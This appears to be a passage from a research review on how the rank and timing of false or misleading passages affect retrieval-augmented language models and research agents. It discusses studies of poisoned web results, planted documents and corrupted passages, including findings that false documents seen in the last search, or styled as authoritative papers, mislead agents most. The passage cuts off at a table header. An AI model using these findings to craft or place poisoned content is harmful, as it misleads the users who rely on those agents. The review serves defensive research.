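Only one of the eight patterns, Mistral's on political questions, looks like a U. Qwen 2.5 7B had the strongest U-shaped curve in the study by Cuconasu and colleagues, but here its weights were either even or tilted toward the end. Llama gave most weight to the start on both kinds of question, although a Llama model of the same size was about equally vulnerable at both ends in the test by Dekel and colleagues. Position bias therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a developer can't measure it once and rely on the result.

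These passages expressed opinions or described people, and nobody designed them to be false. A model might handle a factual error differently. Choosing between two printed options may also make position matter more or less than it would in a freely written answer. Still, the argument about the two ends depends on how much a passage's position affects whether the answer follows it. The experiment measures that effect, and most of the models did not favor both ends.

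Two other findings are reasons to be cautious about the effect of any single rank. Each position had less influence as the number of passages grew from two to five. Some weights in the five-passage gender test were negative, meaning that a passage in that position pushed the answers slightly the other way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting passages may be the reason.

### What the view predicts for each rank

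Suppose a system puts five retrieved passages before the question, and position affects its answers as it affected Qwen 2.5 7B's when Cuconasu and colleagues moved a hard distractor to different positions among weak ones. The table gives the expected distracting effect at three ranks.

| Rank of the hard distractor | Retrieval order, top result first | Inverse order, top result beside the question |
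|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 44% |
| 3 | 28% | 28% |
| 5 | 44% | 36% |

The top and bottom results both do more harm than the middle one, whether the list is in retrieval order or reversed. Reversing it only changes which of the two is worse. In retrieval order, the bottom result is worse, which contradicts the view that the top one always does the most harm.

The result predicted to do the most harm depends on the model. If the model favors the end of the prompt, as Mistral did in the test with planted passages, the bottom result is the most harmful in retrieval order and the top result is the most harmful in inverse order. If it favors the start, as Llama 2 did with correct passages on Natural Questions, it is the other way around. A developer who reverses the list to give the best passage more influence would also give that advantage to a false passage at rank 1. This may matter less in practice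 than the table suggests, because Cuconasu and colleagues found that reordering ordinary search results had little effect on accuracy.

Luo and Chen's shopping experiment is a rough test of this claim. If passages at both ends had the most influence, a single altered page at rank 10, next to the question, should have been nearly as effective as one at rank 1. It was much less effective, which fits a preference for the start better than a U-shaped curve. But the altered pages also differed in content, and those at rank 10 may have been less persuasive, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for the last position.

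The view also makes no clear prediction for a common kind of prompt, in which the question comes before the passages. In the tests with distractors and planted passages, the question came after the passages, so the last passage was both the most recent and the closest to the question. When the question comes first, as in LlamaIndex's plain-text template for revising an answer, the top result is closest to the question and the bottom result is the most recent passage. A false passage could then do the most harm at rank 1 if closeness to the question is what matters, or at the bottom if recency is. An experiment would have to move both the question and the false passage to distinguish the two effects.

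## The case that rank hardly matters once the passage is retrieved

A research agent may run many searches before it writes its report, so the order of any one list of results may be lost by then. Zhu and colleagues found that agents adopted false conclusions about equally often whether the misleading document was at the top or the bottom of the list. They suggest that agents rely more on a document's relevance than on its position.

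Rank would still determine whether a page reaches the agent, because pages below the cutoff are never retrieved. Among the pages that are retrieved, a false one would be about as harmful at the bottom as at the top. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) also emphasizes retrieval: "The bottleneck is exposure, not propagation." The researchers simulated adding a short recommendation for an invented business or product to a web page that research agents often retrieve. Co-STORM, an open-source agent, retrieved the altered page in 61 percent of runs. It cited the page in all of those runs and named the invented business or product in about half of them. But the study did not vary the page's rank, so direct evidence must come from other studies.

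### The MisKnow-Agent experiments

Zhu and colleagues used 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a set of questions that require long reports. For each task, their system, MisKnow-Agent, generated a false conclusion and documents supporting it. For a task on how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain, the false conclusion was that a program called Gaussian 23 has a new keyword that solves the problem and makes simulations at least 17.3 percent more accurate.

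Each document was written as a paper, news article, blog post or social media post, and appeared to come from an institution of high, medium or low authority. There were five institutions at each level, giving 60 documents per task. The final collection has 5,933 documents. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search agreed that it was misleading, and they checked all 100 false conclusions by hand against authoritative sources.

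They tested two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The agents searched the web as usual, with ten results per query by default, and the experimenters mixed false documents into the results. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the finished reports, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with human annotators 99.7 percent of the time.

Without false documents, no agent ever reached the false conclusion. With one, the average adoption rate was 54.7 percent. Zhu and colleagues also split the adoption rate into two parts:

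adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent retrieves a false document × share of those tasks where it adopts the conclusion

With Intern-S1-Pro and up to three false documents, DeerFlow retrieved at least one for 94 percent of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 80.9 percent of those, or 76 percent of all tasks. WebThinker retrieved one for only 72 percent of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 76.4 percent of those, or 55 percent of all tasks. Most of the difference between the frameworks therefore came from retrieval. With Qwen3.5-397B, though, both frameworks retrieved a false document for nearly every task, and DeerFlow's overall adoption rate was 10 points higher because it adopted the false conclusion more often once it had retrieved one.

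### False documents at the front and the back

The rank test used at most three false documents per run, all in the form of papers from high-authority institutions. Relevance to the query determined which of them appeared in the results. Zhu and colleagues then moved those documents to the front of the list, moved them to the back, or left them spread through the list where relevance had ranked them. They do not give exact ranks, but if three of ten results were false, the front would be ranks 1 to 3 and the back ranks 8 to 10.

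Average adoption fell only from 66.2 percent at the front to 64.5 percent at the back, with the spread placement in between. For every combination of framework and model, adoption varied by at most 6 points across the three placements.

Each average covers about 600 reports, from 100 tasks and six combinations. If the reports were independent, the 95 percent interval for the 1.7-point difference between front and back would run from about −4 to +7 points. They aren't independent, because every combination worked on the same tasks, but comparing the same tasks across placements should make the estimate more precise. An average advantage of 10 points for the front is therefore unlikely. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8 points between the highest and lowest of three independent samples of 100 reports. The gap between placements was within 6 points for all six combinations,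 so agents seem to have been misled on largely the same tasks wherever the documents were placed.

This finding is evidence against the view that the top result does the most harm. It is much weaker evidence against the view that documents at both ends of the prompt do the most harm, because that view also predicts similar rates at the front and back, with a lower rate in between. Zhu and colleagues did not test a condition with all the false documents in the middle, and some of the false documents in their spread condition could have been at the top.

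Their documents may also have limited the effect of rank. MisKnow-Agent wrote a search snippet for each document that stated or implied the false conclusion, so an agent could pick up the claim from the results page without opening anything. In Xiao and Yu's tests, part of the top result's advantage came from agents that never opened the lower-ranked document. Those tests also paired one correct document with one incorrect one. Some of MisKnow-Agent's false conclusions concern things that don't exist, such as the Gaussian keyword, and few real pages would contradict them. A false document at the end of the list may therefore have had no contradicting document above it.

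The relevance explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Every document the experimenters moved was relevant enough to appear in the results. To show that agents go by relevance, the experimenters would also have had to vary relevance while keeping rank fixed.

### Late in the list and late in the research

Zhu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the stage at which false documents first appeared. The table gives the adoption rate for each framework, averaged over the three models.

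| First appearance of false documents | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches, during the research | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| In the last search results, just before the final synthesis | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

The false documents had the study's highest adoption rate in the last condition, where the experimenters added them to the end of the list, below all the real results. That would be very surprising if agents mostly trusted whatever came first.

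A false document may be more likely to affect the report if the agent finds it late in its research, even if its rank in the search results makes no difference. A search tool returns the whole list at once, so the agent has the same amount of research left whether the document is at rank 1 or rank 10. After the first search, the agent may search again, find better sources, summarize its notes or drop some of them, and any of these steps could remove a false claim. A claim from the last search goes almost straight into the report.

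WebThinker's results fit this explanation. WebThinker breaks a task into narrow queries, compresses what it finds and drafts the report section by section, whereas DeerFlow passes retrieved documents along more directly. WebThinker adopted false conclusions about half as often as DeerFlow when the misleading documents came in the first search, but slightly more often when they came in the last. Its advantage after the first search seems to come from the work it does after reading a document, since it was no better than DeerFlow at rejecting false claims when it had to write immediately.

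Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found a timing effect in the same direction. They added one unreliable website to the search results for each of 300 test questions covering misinformation, advertising, biased answers, harmful advice and hidden instructions. When the agent had to search exactly three times, the attack succeeded more often if the website appeared in the third search than in the first.

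Their results also suggest that searching after exposure helps. When the website appeared in the first results, it misled GPT-4.1-mini in 50 percent of cases if they forced the model to run three searches, 44 percent with six and 37 percent with nine. When they only allowed more searches, the rate stayed at about 74 percent because the model tended to stop early.

The amount of research remaining may not fully explain the timing effect in MisKnow-Agent. Midway through the process, a false document appeared only if it was relevant to one of the agent's later queries, so some agents may never have retrieved one. The experimenters inserted the documents directly at both the first and last searches, so comparing those two avoids this problem, and the difference was still 45 points. But documents from the last search may be among the most recent text in the prompt when the model writes its report.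 The experiment can't separate that advantage from the lack of further research.

The result of the rank test could also depend on when the agent saw the reordered list, and Zhu and colleagues do not specify which of the agent's searches returned it. The effect of a list's order has more time to fade if the list comes early. Nobody in these studies moved a false document up and down the last list before the agent wrote its report, where an effect of rank would be most likely to last.

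### Source, style and number

The authority of the institution and the type of document also affected adoption of the false documents more than rank did. Average adoption was 61.0 percent for documents from high-authority institutions, 57.7 percent for medium-authority ones and 46.2 percent for low-authority ones. By document type, adoption averaged 61.0 percent for papers, 53.0 percent for blog posts, 44.0 percent for news articles and 37.5 percent for social media posts. The gap between papers and social media posts was 23.5 points, compared with 1.7 points between the front and back of the list.

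These differences support the idea that agents respond to a document's content and apparent source. But the effect of style may be partly due to length. MisKnow-Agent's target length was 1,200 to 2,000 words for a paper and 120 to 300 for a social media post, so a paper gave the agent far more text supporting the false conclusion.

Adding more false documents after the first made little difference. Adoption rose from 54.7 percent with one false document to 59.5 percent with two and 61.0 percent with three, then fell to 60.3 percent with four and 58.3 percent with five. But the rate for Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, doubled from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its search results, so they gave it the false documents as local files, which had no search rank.

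If one false document is often enough to mislead the agent, moving three together may hide an effect of rank, because the agent has three chances to pick up the claim even when they are all at the back of the list. A single document at rank 10 might be less effective, as single altered pages were in Luo and Chen's shopping experiment, although those pages also differed in content.

### A null result with 44 queries

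*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* also concludes that rank has no significant effect. The study covers 13 models and 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Fabricated pages promoted an invented product or service, and an attack counted as successful if the agent recommended it, even with some hedging.

For the rank test, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest overall attack success rate, 31.4 percent. An effect of rank would have been hard to measure on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the attacks never succeeded, or on GPT-5.4-mini, where they succeeded 0.8 percent of the time. Three fabricated pages replaced real results at the top, middle or bottom of a list of up to ten. In one version, the three pages seemed to be independent sources that agreed. In another, one page appeared to be an authority, a review cited it, and a forum post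 cited both.

| Fabricated pages | Top | Middle | Bottom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seemingly independent | 77.3% (34 of 44) | 63.6% (28 of 44) | 76.7% (33 of 43) | .27 |
| Citing one another | 69.0% (29 of 42) | 64.3% (27 of 42) | 65.1% (28 of 43) | .89 |

The counts are inferred from the percentages and p-values that the study reports. A p-value of .27 means that differences at least this large would occur 27 percent of the time if rank had no effect. That is a good reason not to claim an effect, but it doesn't show that there is none.

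A confidence interval gives a better idea of what the test can exclude. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ cases, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is approximately

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the top and middle positions with seemingly independent pages, this is

1.96 × √(0.773 × 0.227/44 + 0.636 × 0.364/44) ≈ 0.19

or 19 points. The measured difference was about 14 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to +32. Between top and bottom, the measured difference was less than 1 point, but the interval still runs from about −17 to +18. With pages that cited one another, the margins are about 20 points.

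A test of this size would probably miss a real effect of 10 percentage points. If the true success rates were 75 percent at the top and 65 percent at the bottom, a comparison with 44 cases at each position would show a statistically significant difference only about 18 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require about 330 cases per position. Because the same queries were used at each position, the researchers could improve the odds somewhat by comparing each query's outcomes across positions, but they treated the three groups as separate samples.

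The success rate was also lowest in the middle in both versions, and with seemingly independent pages it was 13 points lower there than at either end. The two-ends view predicts this pattern. The dip could easily be chance, but it makes the study weak evidence that position is irrelevant.

Zhu and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that placement matters little, because they had about 600 reports per placement instead of about 44 and tested six combinations of framework and model instead of one model. Their result makes a large difference between front and back unlikely, while the smaller study's margin of error includes a 15-point advantage for either the top or the bottom.

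The smaller study is more informative about the number of sources. Success rose from 39 percent with one page to 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three when the pages seemed independent. Copies of the same source had no such effect. An agent may need more support to recommend an unknown brand than to repeat a finding from what looks like a research paper.

### From research agents to a single prompt

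Even a reliable null result for research agents might not apply to a system that retrieves once and answers. Agents often rearrange or discard what they retrieve before they write, as Zhang and colleagues describe for three of them. One of these, OmniThink, cuts pages into pieces and selects the three whose content best matches each section of its report, regardless of their original search rank.

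Co-STORM and STORM join the text of the results and cut it off at a fixed length, which for Co-STORM is 1,000 words per conversation turn. Ten search snippets of about 25 words each would all fit. But if the system joins full web pages in rank order, a long page at the top could fill the space and push out everything below it. Rank could then matter a great deal, even with a model that is no more likely to use the first result than any other.

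An agent may also never open a page it has retrieved, whereas a single prompt contains the text of every passage. When Pagadala and colleagues put a decisive passage in the prompt instead of a neutral one, accuracy rose by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. Those passages were true, but a false page would also have less influence if the agent never opened it than if its text were in the prompt.

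A single prompt resembles the last stage of an agent's research more than the earlier ones, because the model reads the passages in a fixed order and answers without searching again to correct a mistake. The effects of position in such prompts are often only a few points, as in the experiments by Dekel and colleagues, and could easily go undetected in a study of long research reports.

Dong and colleagues tested how rank affected a single-pass system that used GPT-4.1-mini. An unreliable website misled the model in 94.6 percent of cases when it ranked first, 90.1 percent when it was placed randomly in the middle, and 90.5 percent when it ranked last. They conclude that position did not substantially affect the result, though they note that first place was the worst.

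Rates this high leave little room for rank to make a difference. Dong and colleagues kept only test cases that had already misled a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which helps explain why nearly all of them worked. The website failed to mislead GPT-4.1-mini 9.5 percent of the time when it was ranked last and 5.4 percent when it was ranked first. Dong and colleagues ran each of the 300 cases three times. If the three runs of a case count as one observation, the margin of error is about 4 points, roughly the size of the difference, so the advantage of first place is borderline.

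## When true and false passages compete

A false passage usually shares the prompt with true ones. Moving it to the front changes its position and also puts the false claim before the correct one, and either could change the answer. The number of true and false passages may matter too, because a model could still answer correctly when it has four true passages and one false one, wherever the false one appears.

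### One helpful document and one false one

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested how the order of conflicting documents affects language models' answers to health questions. They took the questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of search systems, using 22 from 2020 about COVID-19 treatments and 27 from 2021 about other treatments. TREC's assessors had labeled web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers also used six types of adversarial document written by a language model. The most damaging type was written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer, and the next most damaging imitated harmful pages about the same question.

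GPT-4.1 answered each question with a single document, and then with a pair of documents, one helpful and one false, in each order. Each question had up to ten pairs for each order. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with the medical evidence. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed, with 95 percent intervals for the pairs.

| False document | Alone | Helpful document first | Helpful document second |
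|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch, 2021 questions | 1.7 | 39.1 (33.3–45.0) | 45.0 (39.1–50.8) |
| Imitation, 2021 questions | 7.4 | 41.1 (35.3–47.3) | 48.8 (43.0–55.0) |
| Imitation, 2020 questions | 54.9 | 68.3 (61.9–74.8) | 76.7 (70.8–82.7) |

On the 2021 questions, adding a helpful document raised accuracy by 34 to 43 points, while reversing the order changed it by only 6 to 8. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that order has minimal impact. But in all three comparisons, GPT-4.1 did better when it read the helpful document last. In a system that keeps the retrieval order, the false document would then be the top result, so it did less harm in that position.

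Order could still have an effect even though the intervals overlap. Judging from the percentages, there were about 258 answers per order for 2021 and 202 for 2020. If the two orders were independent samples, the margin of error on each difference would be about 9 points, slightly more than the two larger differences. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because many of the answers concern the same question.

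These three examples are also too few to establish that GPT-4.1 generally favors the last document. The experiment has 42 comparisons between the two orders, covering seven kinds of false document, three ways of wording the question and two sets of questions. The paper shows the other 39 only as bars in a chart, without figures.

### Other models favor the first document

Two later studies used more pairs and found larger effects, mostly in the opposite direction. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses 920 pairs of contradictory web pages on 81 yes-or-no questions from the TREC tracks of 2019, 2021 and 2022. GPT-4o answered correctly 94.5 percent of the time when the true page came first and 81.1 percent when the false page came first. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 83.3 and 78.8 percent. Six small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, showed no common pattern.

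*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on the same pairs. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

| Model | No documents | False page only | True page first | False page first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3 | 34.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| Meditron3 8B | 83.4 | 42.8 | 78.5 | 71.3 |
| Phi-4 | 81.8 | 44.2 | 84.7 | 65.3 |
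| Qwen3 4B | 80.3 | 41.1 | 86.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5 | 56.2 | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.2 | 36.5 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| Average | 82.4 | 42.5 | 82.5 | 71.4 |

All six models answered more accurately when the true page came before the false page that contradicted it. The average gain was 11 points, though Qwen3.5's 2-point difference could be chance. Average accuracy with the true page first was the same as with no documents, and it fell below that level when the false page came first.

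The averages understate how often page order changes an answer, because reversing the order can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Llama's answer changed for 25 percent of the pairs. Putting the false page first changed about 17 percent of its answers from right to wrong and about 8 percent from wrong to right, for a net loss of 9 points. Models could be confident in both orders and still change their answers. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3 8B gave "yes" a probability of nearly 1 with the true page first and nearly 0 with the false page first.

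The difference from the GPT-4.1 result is hard to explain. The developer is probably not the only reason, since OpenAI also made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The clearest figures in the GPT-4.1 study are for fabricated documents, whereas the false documents in HealthContradict were real web pages. GPT-4.1 wrote free-form answers, while Han and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Their prompt also put the question before the documents, so the first page was closest to the question.

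Even small changes in prompt formatting may alter the effect of page order. Both HealthContradict studies tested Meditron3 8B, a medical version of Llama, with the same pages and wording. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues found that order made almost no difference (79.6 against 79.8 percent), while Han and colleagues found a 7-point advantage when the true page came first. The results may differ because Han and colleagues formatted their prompts as chat messages.

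Other recent work suggests that a preference for early passages is common but not universal. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes early text as an anchor when passages conflict. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that putting the correct evidence first clearly helped Qwen3-8B and a Mistral model, but the effect varied with the model and the type of conflict. Models trained to reason at length were less sensitive to order, and o3-mini was the most stable. Han and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of the two Qwen models that had one, so those models might be less sensitive to order in ordinary use.

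### First in the prompt, or just before the truth?

With only two documents, a false document that comes first also comes before the true one. These experiments therefore can't show whether absolute position matters or only the order of the two claims. With a longer list, experimenters can test these separately by keeping the false passage in one position and placing the true one before or after it.

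In Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment with hard distractors, accuracy averaged about 74.5 percent whether the relevant passage came before or after a distractor fixed in third place. This is some evidence against the idea that coming first gives a claim an advantage. But the result comes from one model, and a distractor doesn't necessarily contradict the correct answer. Order could matter more when two passages directly contradict each other.

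### Eight passages against two

Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 ten passages at a time, with eight supporting one answer and two supporting the other. When eight were helpful, GPT-4.1 answered every question from 2021 correctly, as long as the question's wording didn't suggest the wrong answer. When eight were written from scratch to support the wrong answer, accuracy was 4.35 percent, even when the question's wording suggested the right one. These percentages are based on few questions, since 4.35 percent matches one correct answer out of 23.

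This test can't isolate the effect of order, because the majority always came first. In one set, helpful passages filled places 1 to 8 and false ones places 9 and 10. In the other, false passages filled places 1 to 8 and helpful ones places 9 and 10. Switching between the sets changed both the number of false passages and their position. Separating the two effects would have required sets in which the two minority passages came first.

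The number of passages on each side probably explains most of the result. Accuracy differed by about 96 points between the two sets, whereas reversing a pair of pages never changed it by more than 20 points in the HealthContradict studies. If GPT-4.1 does give more weight to later passages, the order helped the minority passages. If it gives more weight to earlier ones, as GPT-4o did, order accounts for some of the 96 points.

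In a further test, a reranker chose the ten passages from the whole collection. On the 2021 questions, about 94 percent of its choices were adversarial, and accuracy was 17.3 percent with wording that suggested the right answer. Adversarial documents made up about three quarters of the collection, so the 94 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a real search would return them.

### Order and number in the same models

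Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, varied both order and number on models that are now several generations old. They first asked each model a question without any evidence and had it write a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. The contest was therefore between a passage that agreed with the model's memory and one that contradicted it, and either could be true. The researchers measured how often the model kept its original answer:

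memorization ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + contrary answers)

The table gives this ratio as a percentage for PopQA. The first two columns of figures cover one passage on each side, and the last two cover three passages in random order.

| Model | Memory passage first | Memory passage second | One for memory, two against | Two for memory, one against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
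| ChatGPT | 46.7 | 40.1 | 30.0 | 86.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 38.6 | 72.2 | 15.8 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.3 | 82.8 | 34.6 | 83.7 |

For GPT-4, reversing the order of the passages changed the ratio by about 2 points, while switching which side had the majority changed it by 41. ChatGPT slightly favored the first passage. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 strongly favored the second, and for Llama 2 the order of two passages had as large an effect as which side had the majority.

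Llama 2's sensitivity to order depended on the task. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning, order changed the model's ratio by only 2 points. The comparison with the number of passages is also imperfect, because Xie and colleagues used human-written text, such as Wikipedia passages, for some of the additional evidence. Both the type of text and the number of passages may have affected the answers.

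### One, two or three corrupted passages

Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) measured more directly how the number of altered passages affects answers, but on a small system. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 37 different questions, each with three retrieved passages. Simple rules changed a name or a number in some of the passages, or inserted a negation. The table groups the answers by how many passages the rules actually changed. "Correct answers lost" is the percentage of the answers originally correct with clean passages that were no longer correct after the change. The last two columns are percentages of all answers.

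| Passages corrupted | Correct answers lost | 95% interval | Planted claim appears | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0–1.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 25.0–47.6 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 40.1–66.5 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 51.5–92.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

The first corrupted passage lowered the score the most, but the second and third each lowered it by another 18 points. Additional false passages also raised attack success in Zou and colleagues' experiment, but they made little difference to the research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested.

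The exact slope is uncertain because the rows cover different sets of questions. A rule could change a passage only if it found something to change, such as a number. The row with no corrupted passages contains the cases where the rules found nothing. The model declined to answer in 31 percent of those cases, compared with 12 percent across all the questions with clean passages. The passages that the rules left unchanged were probably less informative.

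Fasolino didn't vary the position of the corrupted passages. Because each one replaced a true passage, the 36-point loss with one corrupted passage may partly reflect missing evidence rather than the effect of the false claim.

### Why so few answers repeated the false claim

With all three passages corrupted, the model lost 72 percent of its correct answers, but the planted claim appeared in only 15 percent of answers. A small part of this gap comes from the figures' different denominators. A larger part comes from refusals, which count as lost answers. The prompt's instructions were to answer only from the passages and to say "Not enough information" if they were insufficient, and the model refused more often as the number of corrupted passages rose.

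The type of change also mattered. The model repeated a changed name or number in about 15 percent of cases and an inserted negation in about 1 percent, although the program that checked the answers may have missed some negations. Some corrupted passages were plainly incoherent, such as one that put the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", and a model may decline to answer after reading such a passage.

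Even the 15 percent figure overstates how often the model adopted the planted claim. Fasolino counted any answer that contained the claim, but 58 percent of those answers quoted it and then gave no definite answer, on the grounds that the passages were insufficient.

In an older experiment with a different prompt, most of the correct answers that models lost changed to the false answer. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, inserted one contradictory passage at a random place among five retrieved ones. Their basic prompt didn't ask the model to watch for conflicts or missing answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini lost 25 percent of its previously correct answers, including 16 percent that changed to the false answer. Across eight models, 12 to 33 percent of correct answers changed to the false one. A language model wrote Park and Lee's passages, so they were probably more coherent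 than Fasolino's edited ones.

Coherence seems to make false claims more persuasive. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models tested, by a median of 19 points. Fasolino's adoption rates may therefore be too low for passages written to persuade.

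### What the model already knows

Xie and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep their original answers on popular subjects, perhaps because those subjects came up more often in training. For the most popular subjects, GPT-4's memorization ratio was about 80 percent.

But the prompt can prevent a model from using what it learned in training. The model Fasolino tested answered 84 percent of the questions correctly without any passages and 78 percent with clean ones. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, because it followed the prompt's instruction to rely only on the passages.

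A misleading passage can also change an answer that a model would otherwise get right. Without any documents, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 86 percent of the TREC questions about COVID-19 and 89 percent of those about other treatments. With one harmful web page, its accuracy fell to 70 percent on the COVID-19 questions and 38 percent on the others. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models more thoroughly to resist misinformation about the pandemic. The harmful pages also came from different collections, so those about COVID-19 may have been less convincing.

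The effect of a model's own knowledge on its sensitivity to order is less clear. In Han and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5 9B had the highest accuracy without documents and was the least sensitive to order. Qwen3 8B was almost as accurate without documents, but its accuracy fell by 15 points when the false page came first.

### How the user words the question

Amirshahi and colleagues asked each question in a neutral form and in two forms that revealed what the user believed. One question was whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema, which it can. In one version, the user began "My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema" and asked how it works. In the other, the user said they had heard this and didn't believe it.

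When GPT-4.1 was given a harmful web page with the 2021 questions, its accuracy was 51 percent if the user's wording leaned toward the truth, 38 percent if it was neutral and 33 percent if it leaned away from the truth. This 18-point range is more than twice the largest difference that Amirshahi and colleagues report from changing the order of passages for the same model. Wording made almost no difference with the documents written from scratch, because accuracy was below 5 percent for all three wordings.

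The paper concludes that wording had the same effect across models and datasets, but its tables contain exceptions. With harmful pages about COVID-19, Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 67 percent of the time when the user's wording leaned toward the truth and 71 percent when it leaned against it. The three pairs with exact figures also can't show whether wording changes the effect of order. Two use wording that leans toward the truth, and the third may as well. The paper labels it neutral, but its 54.9 percent baseline matches the figure for wording that leans toward the truth, not the 39.9 percent listed for neutral wording.

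## Why rank and content are hard to separate in real retrieval

In most experiments so far, researchers chose where each passage went. In a working system, the retriever orders passages by their content. If false passages at the top of real search results do more harm than those lower down, their rank may be the cause, or the passages that reach the top may be more persuasive and would do as much harm anywhere in the list.

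Suppose that, whatever their rank, false passages that state a wrong answer directly mislead a model 60 percent of the time, and vague ones mislead it 20 percent of the time. The retriever tends to rank direct passages higher, so they make up 80 percent of the false passages at rank 1 but only 20 percent of those at rank 5. False passages would then mislead the model 52 percent of the time at rank 1 and 28 percent at rank 5, even though rank itself has no effect on the model.

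### How false passages reach the top

Planted passages often rank very high. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the PoisonedRAG method to add five false passages per question to large collections, then tested five retrievers. Depending on the retriever, a false passage ranked first for 83 to 98 percent of HotpotQA questions and 47 to 88 percent of Natural Questions. With every retriever, at least one false passage was in the top ten for at least 97 percent of HotpotQA questions and 83 percent of Natural Questions.

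In one of their examples, the question is how many episodes are in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*. The closest match in the original collection, a note about how the ratings were measured, had a similarity score of 1.216. The planted passage, which gives the number of episodes as 24 instead of 23, scored 1.406. It ranked higher because it answers the question, which is also a reason for a model to believe it.

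Su and colleagues then wrote true passages in the same way, and these ranked first at least as often as the false ones with every retriever. With one retriever on Natural Questions, true passages ranked first 75 percent of the time and false ones 54 percent. The passages therefore ranked high mainly because they fit the question closely, whether or not their answers were right.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found in *BiRD* that planted documents were concentrated at the top of the ranking when five of them competed with the 20 most relevant genuine documents for each question. A single false document would probably rank first less often than these studies suggest, because five planted documents have more chances to do so.

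### Better retrievers bring worse distractors

Ordinary passages that happen to mislead show a similar pattern. Cuconasu and colleagues ran questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA through BM25 and the dense retriever BGE, each with and without a reranker. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one hard distractor among the top results, and Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy when given the top five in retrieval order.

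| Retrieval method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1 | 50.5 | 66.5 | 51.2 |
| BM25 with reranker | 49.3 | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.3 |
| BGE | 49.8 | 62.8 | 76.1 | 68.0 |
| BGE with reranker | 52.7 | 65.5 | 76.1 | 68.5 |

The reranker only reordered the first 25 results, so it couldn't change how many questions had a hard distractor among them. But it moved hard distractors up the list. With BM25, it raised the share of questions with a hard distractor in the top five from 37 to 49 percent. Passages near the bottom of the lists had almost no distracting effect, so comparing a misleading passage at rank 1 with an irrelevant one at rank 20 doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

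The better retrieval methods still produced more accurate answers, because they also found more relevant passages. Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that, for more than 60 percent of questions, retrievers return passages that reduce accuracy, but their figures don't quite support this. They classify a passage as a hard distractor by its effect when the model reads it alone, and it may do much less harm in a prompt that also contains the right answer.

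### Five ways to order the same passages

If the top-ranked passages include both the best evidence and the worst distractors, moving them to an influential position could help or hurt. Cuconasu and colleagues tested five ways of ordering the same retrieved passages on 1,500 questions. Three were retrieval order, inverse order and random order, and the other two were based on their earlier controlled experiments. The order labeled "best for evidence" in the table put the highest-ranked passages where the model had made the best use of a correct passage. The "least distraction" order put them where a hard distractor had done the least harm. The table gives accuracy in percent with the top five passages from BGE and the reranker.

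| Model | Retrieval order | Inverse | Random | Best for evidence | Least distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
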